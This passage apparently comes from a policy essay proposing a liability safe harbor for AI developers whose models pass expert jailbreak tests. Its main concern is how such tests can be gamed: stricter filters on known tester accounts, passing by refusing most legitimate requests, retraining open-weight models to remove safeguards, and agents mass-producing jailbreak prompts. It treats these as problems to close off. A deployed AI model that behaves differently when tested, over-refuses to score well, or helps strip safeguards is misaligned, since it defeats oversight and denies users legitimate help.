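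A developer could also cheat by applying stricter filters to accounts that it knew belonged to testers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce pollution only when they detected an official emissions test. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts and not announce themselves. A developer could instead pass by refusing almost everything, unless the standard limited how many legitimate requests a model may refuse.

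Regulators would have to choose carefully what the experts try to extract, because the institute's tests showed that a model can be much better protected against biological misuse than against other harm. A developer that passed a test on biological weapons should not be protected from the widow's claim, since the test didn't cover fraud. Legislators could prevent this by limiting the protection to the kinds of harm tested. Regulators would also have to specify which tools the experts may use, because an expert with an AI agent that writes and tries thousands of prompts may do in an hour what used to take a week.

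An open-weight model would need a different test, because an attacker can retrain it instead of searching for a jailbreak. The experts could measure how much time and computing power it takes to remove the safeguards. Most current open-weight models would probably fail a demanding version of that test, and their developers would have to defend themselves under the ordinary liability rules.

Even a good test measures only how hard it is to find a new jailbreak, not how easy it is to reuse a known one. The safe harbor should therefore require developers to respond to reported jailbreaks within a set time, and developers who don't should lose their protection against claims over those jailbreaks. With a 30-day limit, the developer in the widow's case would have lost its protection a month before the swindler contacted her.
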